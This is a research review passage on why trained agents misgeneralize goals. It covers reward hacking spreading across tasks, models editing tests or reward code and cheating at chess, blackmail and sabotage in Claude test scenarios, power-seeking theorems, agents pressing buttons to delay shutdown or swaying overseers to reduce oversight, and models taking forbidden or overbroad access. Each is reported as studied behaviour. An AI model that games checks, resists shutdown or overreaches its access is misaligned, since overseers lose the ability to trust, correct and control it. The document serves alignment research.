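If two goals earn the same reward in every training level, the reward doesn't favour either one. Even after designers separate the cheese from the corner and the dish, a mouse may still be following some other feature that the cheese always has, such as its colour. Regret-based training doesn't remove the problem, because its guarantee covers only levels the adversary can build. What the mouse learns depends on the design of its network, its starting weights, any earlier training and chance.

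Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line was placed randomly each time, so the agent couldn't learn to go to a fixed location instead. They then offered the agent a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 attempts, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to get there. Every training maze was consistent with both seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so whether the agent learned the right goal depends on which of these the designers wanted.

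Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They first noticed that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. Agents may therefore have preferred the gem partly because it was easier to see. But when they redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, their first agent still preferred the yellow gem.

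They then trained 100 agents by the same procedure, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line and others for the gem. Most still navigated the maze competently.

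The explanation seems to be how the agent receives colour. Each picture arrives as three grids, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from either. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red grid cannot see a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid sees both objects, and the line has the familiar shape. In 100 further agents trained on black backgrounds, the preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Much of what looked like a choice between colour and shape was thus an arbitrary choice of grid, though some agents did not fit the pattern.

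The red line had hidden most of these differences. Retrained copies of an agent that agree on one unfamiliar test may still have learned different things and disagree on the next. Some differences are also very rare. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the true rate is one in 512, a developer who trained 100 copies would have about an 82% chance of never seeing such an agent.

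Similarity still gives some guidance, since in Brown and Young's model an agent values an unfamiliar object according to the features it shares with earlier goals. But designers may not know which similarities matter to the network. For example, some of these agents acted as if a green line were not there, which few people would have guessed.

### A list of failures or a check

Suppose developers train a coding agent until it no longer edits test files, reads the expected answers or ends the program early. The agent may have learned only that these three things don't work, or it may have learned to check whether any means would accomplish the task before using it.

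If the agent has learned a list, it should use a fourth exploit about as often as before, unless that exploit resembles one on the list. If it has learned a check, its use of all exploits should fall together, even those with no obvious similarity. The hypotheses also predict different behavior when a listed means becomes appropriate. For example, if a user asks the agent to correct a mistaken test, an agent with a list would hesitate or refuse to edit the test file, while an agent with a check would go ahead.

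An agent that checked only whether a means would be rewarded would still use any unfamiliar exploit that earned reward, so developers need it to check whether the means fits the task they intended.

### Exploits left out of training

In an early test, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks they could game, beginning with flattery of the user's opinions. Some models went on to rewrite the code that computed their reward. When the researchers retrained a model not to game the early tasks, it tampered with its reward less often but did not stop. The reduction is evidence against the idea that a model learns only a list of specific means to avoid. However, the model had recently learned to game those tasks, so retraining may have undone some of that learning without teaching it to avoid gaming in general.

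The evidence that exploitation spreads is stronger than the evidence that restraint does. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* reports that a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, after training on four sets of tasks it could game, gamed four other sets 2.6 times as often as before. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, models trained on harmless exploits went on to exploit unfamiliar reward functions and to cheat at chess by altering the game's files. Different exploits therefore seem to depend on something they share, which training might also weaken. But penalizing one exploit would not necessarily weaken what they share.

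Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Countdown-Code*. Their models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression equal to a target. Each model wrote its expression in one file but could also edit a second file, which contained the test. Some cheated by editing the test so that it always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96% of problems.

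They repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty $p$ for tampering with the files. An honest solution earned 1, a tampered one earned $1-p$, and a failed attempt earned 0. Even with the largest penalty, 0.75, tampering earned 0.25, so a model that could not solve a problem still gained by cheating. Cheating nevertheless fell below 20%.

The researchers then gave the models ordinary programming problems, where they could cheat by writing the answers to the visible tests directly into the code. Training had never penalized this. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, 38% cheated for models trained without the penalty and 15% for those trained with the largest one. On a harder set of problems, the share fell from 14% to 3%.

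This is the clearest case here of a penalty on one exploit reducing another, and we would not expect it if the model had learned only a strict list of penalised exploits. But before this training, the original model had cheated on only 3% of the first set of problems. The penalty removed about two thirds of the increase that training had caused, and the penalised model still cheated five times as often as the original. It may have learned a weaker habit of cheating, rather than a restraint on it. Another language model judged which solutions were cheating, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial.

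### When one exploit closes and others still pay

A model still in training is in a different situation because unfamiliar exploits may earn it reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a second language model as judge. Some judges accept empty answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers taught the model to produce 14 kinds of empty answer occasionally and observed which one became dominant.

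They predicted the winner from what they call exposure, the number of rewarded exploits of one kind that the model produces per training step. With 256 answers per step,

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \hat p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $\hat p$ is how often the model produces that kind of answer before training and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. If the model gives an empty answer 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about 3.1. The kind with the highest exposure took over first in all 12 of the main runs where any did, and no kind with an exposure below 1.92 took over in those runs. Exposure predicts only the first winner, however. In three further runs, a kind that had started with an exposure below 1.5 later replaced it.

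In four other runs, the researchers used a rule to close one loophole and left the rest open. When they closed the one that the judge accepted most often, the same exploit dominated as before. When they closed the exploit that had dominated, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other than in the original 300-step runs. Learning that one empty answer failed evidently did little or nothing to stop the model from using the others.

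The list hypothesis predicts this result, but the result doesn't rule out the check hypothesis. Training kept rewarding the other exploits, so it would have weakened any reluctance to use them. Also, when a rule closed a loophole, using it earned no reward, the same as an honest mistake, rather than an additional penalty. Under either hypothesis, developers can't count on closing some loopholes to keep a model from exploiting the ones they leave open, but they may be able to predict which one it will find next.

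Retraining the grader on the exploits found so far may not be enough either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that models still exploited a retrained reward model in tasks such as creative writing. Its alternative is to keep looking for exploits during training and penalise each one as it appears, so developers have to keep extending the list of penalised exploits.

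### Detectors that recognise unfamiliar exploits

Developers could put the check in the grader instead of the agent. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to exploit a reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity. When they then trained a new model, the auditor estimated the probability that each answer was genuine, and they multiplied the reward by a power of that estimate. With a power of 2, an answer with an estimate of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with an estimate of 0.21 keeps 4%.

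The researchers tested each auditor on three exploits it had not trained on: sycophancy (giving in to a user who wrongly disagrees), padding answers, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. The table shows how the new models behaved.

| Auditor's training | Sycophantic answers | Average length | Gamed coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
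| Length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Coding | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

An auditor trained on length reduced sycophancy 89% as much as one trained on sycophancy itself, but an auditor trained on sycophancy reduced gaming in code only 31% as much as one trained on code. Transfer was strongest between length and sycophancy, the two exploits that concern how an answer reads.

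These results show that a detector can recognise some exploits it has never seen. They do not show that an agent would refrain from such exploits, because the auditor still reduced the reward that the new models learned from. Such a detector could still make an unfamiliar exploit unrewarding before anyone had described it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity using patterns derived from coding exploits. The model then also used exploits much less often on 309 tasks in ordinary language. This hints at a shared internal representation of exploiting, which a general check would need. But the researchers tuned the method on 91 examples from the new tasks and built some patterns specifically for them. Because they also imposed the restraint from outside, the result is no evidence that the model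 would have used the representation that way by itself.

### Stating the reason

Reward alone is consistent with several goals, but developers can also train language models on text that states which goal they intend. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same conversations about cheese, which favoured, for example, cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The cheese conversations fitted both values, just as the yellow line fitted both colour and shape, and the stated reason determined which value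 the model learned.

However, part of the benefit of adding an explanation may not come from its content. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small model on mathematics answers that ended with a boxed result, then measured how often it boxed its answers to other questions. It did so 10.3% of the time after training on the answers alone, and 94.5% when each training answer began with the statement that the model always boxes its final answer. But a neutral sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set of problems also raised the rate, to 62.5%. This increase was more than half of the full improvement, and the researchers could not explain it. Other neutral sentences helped less. The statement about boxing was also closer to a rule than to a reason, so the experiment does not test whether understanding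 a purpose helps.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer for more serious behaviour. In test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime when this helped it reach its goal. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI in a very similar situation refused to do these things. Misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

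The more informative experiment used training conversations less like the tests, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on these reduced misbehaviour to about 1% with roughly a tenth as much text as the 10,000 examples. The rate was 19% without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. Training on the advice also worked better than training on near-copies of the tests in a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike them. This pattern is consistent with models learning a list of specific cases from the near-copies and something more general from the advice.

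Li and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of lesson directly. They wrote three documents around the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, divided them into many smaller rules. Both longer documents reduced misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations. Models trained on only the five rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful act. In one Qwen model, explanations reduced this from 20% to 2%, and smaller rules reduced it to 12%.

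Training on stated reasons does not always generalize far beyond the training documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the right action, including why they rejected the alternative. Another model was trained on documents about AIs choosing the wrong action. After further training in reasoning, the first model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. The two performed about equally on most conversational tests, and when they acted as agents, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without such documents.

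Differences in later training may explain part of the contrast. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the desired behaviour, and neither worked nearly as well alone. OpenAI followed its documents with mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training. In one of the models that de la Fuente and Conmy examined, later harmless training could erase the desired behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact.

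Of these experiments, OpenAI's agent tests come closest to exploiting a grader, because they included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it. So far, stating reasons has reduced misconduct most when training was not rewarding that misconduct at the time.

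## Can training environments stop resources and influence from paying off?

Money, computing power and access to other people's systems help with almost any goal, so an agent that has learned to gather them has learned something true about their usefulness. Designers can make gathering them not worthwhile under particular conditions, but they cannot remove that general usefulness the way they can break the link between the corner and the cheese.

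### Why most goals favour having options

The best-known formal results come from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the return of the best policy for goal $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

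Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Behind the wide door, it can choose one of three outcomes to keep permanently. Behind the narrow door, there is only one outcome. A goal gives each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. The best outcome behind the wide door is worth 0.75 on average, while the single outcome behind the narrow door is worth 0.5 on average. These averages are the POWER of the two positions. The wide door is the better choice for 75% of goals, since the best of the four outcomes is behind it that often.

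The theorems generalise this example to environments with finitely many states. They require that, after some relabelling of states, the larger set of possible futures contains the smaller one. For choices between moves, the agent must also have no other way to reach the states that either move leads to. Under these conditions, for any initial assignment of rewards to states, at least as many reshufflings of those rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reshufflings favour avoiding it. However, a move that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, a move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than a move to a state with 2/3.

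Now suppose designers charge a toll $t$ for the wide door. The share of goals for which it remains the better choice is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} - t + \tfrac{t^4}{4}.$$

| Toll | Average advantage of the wide door | Goals that still favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 27% |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | −0.75 | 0% |

A toll of 0.25 makes the doors equal on average, but one door is still better for almost every individual goal. If the best outcome behind the wide door is worth 0.9 under an agent's goal and the outcome behind the narrow door is worth 0.5, the agent should take the wide door, since it keeps 0.65 after the toll. If the best outcome behind the wide door is worth only 0.6, it should take the narrow door. Only a toll of 1 deters an agent whatever its goal, and the agent would then be right to avoid the wide door whatever was behind it.

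The right toll also depends on how much the extra options offer. With nine outcomes behind the wide door instead of three, a toll of 0.4 would be needed to equalise the averages. If the values ranged from 0 to 100, a toll of 0.25 would deter almost no agents. *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes a similar point about ambitious goals, which benefit so much from additional resources that seeking power becomes worthwhile even when it has greater downsides.

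### Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

Training rarely produces an optimal policy, so later papers relaxed that condition. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, considers every goal that would have produced the best behaviour in training. Such goals can assign any reward to states the agent never visited. If one of them favours shutting down in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent could keep returning to produces another goal that fits the training equally well. This new goal favours staying on if the agent discounts future reward only slightly. If there are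 ten such states, each goal that favours shutdown has ten counterparts that favour staying on.

This makes shutdown unlikely only if training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects that assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). If it were true, an agent trained not to steal garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino garden snake, because it had never seen one. In practice, agents learn features, such as what theft is, that carry over to new cases. He is right that the possible goals are not equally likely, but the features an agent learns can be quite arbitrary, as with the maze agents that looked for yellow in only one colour grid.

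Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so we learn little from how it would behave if those rewards were reshuffled. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most goals would favour going to Dreamland. If we object that a sensible agent would regard those states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to whether an agent would avoid shutdown, too. He also points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he doesn't rob banks, because he cares about other people and the law as well.

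The theorems therefore don't estimate how likely a trained agent is to seek power, but they do show the problem designers face. If an agent's goal doesn't depend on how the agent reaches it, extra options rarely hurt, so designers have to give the agent a reason to do without them.

### Levels in which acquisition is a bad deal

In the simplest design, the environment contains more of a resource than the agent can use, as with the surplus keys. The agent loses only the time it spends gathering the surplus. If it can transfer a company's whole budget with a single click, it loses no extra time by taking too much, so training doesn't discourage the excess.

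Designers can instead make resources take more time or effort to acquire than they save. For example, if a coding agent needs ten minutes to request a faster computer that would save it four, it does better to keep using the slow one. The request must be quick in some levels, or the agent may learn never to make it. With both kinds of level, the agent learns to compare the time a request takes with the time it saves, and after deployment the same comparison will favour acquiring resources wherever they are easy to get.

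Randomly confiscating resources can teach an agent to hoard them. If an agent needs one unit of computing time and each unit it holds independently has a 50% chance of disappearing before use, holding one unit is enough only half the time, but holding three leaves it with at least one 87.5% of the time. Taking the whole stock at once removes the incentive to hold extra units, but confiscation then has to be very common to discourage the agent from acquiring any. If having a resource adds 1 to the agent's reward and obtaining it subtracts 0.2, the agent still gains on average unless the environment takes the resource at least 80% of the time. Confiscation also gives an agent a reason to hide its stock if it can.

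Another design uses tasks that the agent can complete equally well without extra access. As with free key presses at zero contingency, the agent then has no incentive to stop using the extra access unless using it takes longer or is penalized.

### Charging for power, and other remedies

Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), leaves resources as useful as they were and charges the agent for gaining them. Designers choose some auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue, and track how well it could achieve each of them. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets it out, the reward becomes

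$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\rvert}{\text{Scale}(s)},$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return available for auxiliary goal $i$ after action $a$, $a_0$ is a baseline action such as doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. The scale can be the total return available after the baseline action. Suppose the agent could get 10 on each of two auxiliary goals by doing nothing first, and seizing another team's budget would raise both figures to 15. The charge is $\lambda$ × 10/20, or half of $\lambda$. Breaking equipment that lowers both figures to 5 would cost the same, because the formula counts losses as well as gains.

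Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for an agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects. But the basic formula can miss power that the agent gains gradually. In an example from the 2019 paper, the agent will be shut down unless it disables the off switch within two steps, and the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.99, disabling the switch now makes a return of 100 available. Waiting a step still leaves 99 available, because the agent could disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent keeps running. The remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction and compare the agent's options at the end.

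Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, address one kind of power, the ability to keep running. They extend an approach that Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried on very simple agents. An agent plays the same small grid many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

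$$r = \lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same running time, $k$ is the number of running times available, $m$ is the most it could collect in that time, and $\lambda$ is now a constant below 1. With two running times and $\lambda$ = 0.9, repeating the first round's choice in the second multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent cannot remember earlier rounds, so its best policy is to choose the running time at random and then collect as much as it can.

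The training carried over to new grids and new written versions of the task. A small Llama model trained to be neutral pressed the button in 436 of 1,000 new prompts, whereas one with ordinary training always pressed it. In 100 other prompts, a model could get more reward by influencing a human overseer to reduce oversight. The model with ordinary training did so 91% of the time and the neutral model 47%. The neutral model's rate is about what choosing at random would give, so it shows indifference more than restraint. In a later version of the paper, Cullen and colleagues tested models that could influence when they would be shut down only by paying. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model.

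A neutral agent can collect much less than an ordinary one. If a short run yields a coin worth 2 and a long run yields a coin worth 4, a neutral agent averages 3 and an ordinary agent gets 4. If the second coin is worth 100, the averages are 51 and 100. Thorstad objects that this loss has no upper limit, and that Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness leaves it out because it compares the agent only with the best possible run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that in less predictable environments a neutral agent would behave as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown, which would let it remain useful. Neutrality also doesn't prevent acquisition in general, since an agent that doesn't mind when it stops may still want money to use before then.

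Designers can also withhold access altogether. An agent without another team's password can't spend that team's budget, whatever it has learned. But it also can't do jobs that require the password, and nobody finds out what it would do if it came across one. Gates that approve or block each action separately are more flexible but less reliable. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites tests of one such gate, the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent. It missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions in Anthropic's own test and up to 81% in an outside one.

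### Do language models take more than they need?

Early tests used games such as MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023), a set of text adventures with labels for the ethical consequences of each choice. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), MACHIAVELLI's power score adds up an agent's effects on physical energy, money, other people's well-being and social standing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that the models trained to maximise game points took the most power-seeking actions. Since a game can award points for gaining power, this doesn't show that models seek more power than their task requires.

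More recent tests measure acquisition against what a task requires. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) made seven models administrators of a Linux computer and gave them 2,800 tasks that required no extra power. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven, also served as the judge and flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking. Human reviewers confirmed 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. After this correction, the models' rates ranged from zero to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but it often started on later tasks and invented the instructions for them, so some of its apparent power-seeking was probably confusion. Before correction, the score for acquiring resources was 3.7% for GPT-5-mini and below 1% for every other model. Power-seeking of all kinds was about nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns as in those that took five or fewer.

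Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closest to asking whether models want resources for their own sake. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget or submitting a job under a more privileged account. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The researchers also varied whether the shortcut was permitted, whether it was useful and whether the official procedure worked.

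| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | Works | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted, useful | Works | 8.1% |
| Permitted, useless | Works | 0.5% |

The models almost never took the shortcut when it was permitted but useless. This is expected if they take resources to finish the job, and it suggests that they have little separate tendency to seek resources, so training would have little to remove. They took forbidden shortcuts most often when nothing else would complete the task, and telling them that success was critical made no difference. But the tasks were short, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases.

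Overreach is much more common when nobody has forbidden it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task, but three have narrow permissions and three have broad ones. Six of eleven models chose a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks, and Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Models chose broad tools more often after temporary errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two.

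*SysAdmin* reports lower rates than ToolPrivBench partly because the two define the behaviour differently. Azarm and colleagues told their judge not to flag unneeded administrator rights where using them was standard practice, but ToolPrivBench counts similar behaviour. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce its use of unneeded privileges. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, such training cut a Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

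### Training against excess

Yang and colleagues also trained models on new tasks of the same design. A narrow tool always failed on the first call and worked on the second, whereas a broad tool worked immediately. Because the environment itself made the broad tool quicker, the reward had to favor narrow tools. It was 1 for finishing with narrow tools alone and −1 for using a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. After training with worked examples and reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool unnecessarily in 27% of the test tasks.

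Tu and Tu tested how far such training reaches. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 1,500 tasks involving files, commands and online services. Every action gets a score from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, such as changing data, reading secrets or affecting many things at once. Each task has an allowance $z_{\text{req}}$ for each kind, and the penalty depends on the excess,

$$\Delta = \max(z - z_{\text{req}},\,0),$$

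where $z$ is the highest score the agent reaches. If a task allows 0.5 for changing data and the agent reaches 0.8, the excess is 0.3. The researchers later trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench. In the table, a safe success means that the agent completed the task properly without excess authority.

| Test | Before training | After 1,500 tasks | After 400 more |
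|---|---|---|---|
| Safe successes on new tasks in the same system | 64.4% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Unneeded broad tools, ToolPrivBench | 45.2% | 45.0% | 38.1% |
| The same, with an instruction to use the least privilege | 41.2% | 37.9% | 26.7% |

Within the training system, the model succeeded safely in all 1,020 attempts at kinds of task it had never trained on. On ToolPrivBench, which has a different interface and different tasks, the original training made no difference unless the prompt asked for restraint. The model seems to have learned a habit tied to its training context. Training added 988 safe successes within the system but reduced attempts with excess authority by only 109, so the gains came more from skill than from restraint. These results are from the best of three training runs; the other two reached only about 86% on a smaller set of test tasks.

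Both experiments relied on a penalty for excess. No published study seems to have made acquisition unprofitable through the environment's dynamics alone and then tested the agent in a different environment.

### Would an agent learn only that power does not pay here?

Even if such training worked perfectly in every training level, a capable agent might learn only that resources don't help in environments like those used in training, and start gathering them wherever they do. An agent that plans can do this without a leftover habit. It can work out that a company's bank account would help it, even if no training level ever rewarded it for holding money. Decorrelating training can lower the value an agent has stored for having resources, but it can't stop the agent from working out when they would help.

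*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalties may also teach an agent to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching, because power often leads to results that earn reward and supervisors punish only the attempts they notice. Levels in which the resource really is useless avoid this problem.

Training may still shape which plans an agent considers at all. Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that it might reinforce habits of thought that steer an agent away from plans involving harmful power-seeking. He also notes that an agent could come to value power for itself because power accompanied good performance in training. Levels that break this correlation are well suited to preventing that, provided they come early. Brown and Young's agents kept valuing the features of an old goal through a whole further stage of training,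 so preventing an agent from coming to value surplus resources is probably easier than removing that value later.

Even early reinforcement learning may come too late for language models, though, because they have already been trained on many accounts of what money and influence can do. A habit of not considering plans to acquire them might also last only while the ordinary route works. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed from the records that models had used a shortcut to complete the task in 83 runs, and in 74 of these the model had tried the official procedure first. Tests of restraint should therefore include tasks in which taking the resource is forbidden, easy and the only way to succeed. No experiment has yet compared early with late training against acquisition, so the reply remains a plausible conjecture.

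### The price of doing without

An agent that avoids resources too broadly will do its job worse. An agent that can choose any door gets the best of four outcomes, worth 0.8 on average. If it learned never to use the wide door because of a high toll in training, it averages 0.5, even after the designers remove the toll. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, found that an agent's influence over future states correlates strongly with its performance in text games and in tasks with websites and tools. Some of this correlation may arise only because able agents have more influence, but many tasks do consist of gaining control of something, such as a file, a booking or a machine.

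Penalising only the excess avoids much of the loss. Tu and Tu's model completed 99.3% of the test tasks in their system, and its score on a separate test of choosing tools rose slightly, from 81.9% to 83.6%. Yang and colleagues' models lost at most 3.3 points on the same kind of test. But somebody has to decide how much is enough for each task, and Tu and Tu concede that their allowances may be wrong in places. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that other models could predict how much power a task needs before an agent starts it. That is feasible for correcting a date in a database but much harder for a months-long research project, where neither the agent nor its supervisors start with a reliable estimate of the money or computing required.

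Observing a correct limit can also leave work unfinished. In one of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tasks, a cloud service was 500 credits short, and the official ways of covering the gap did not work. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without the required approval. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete.
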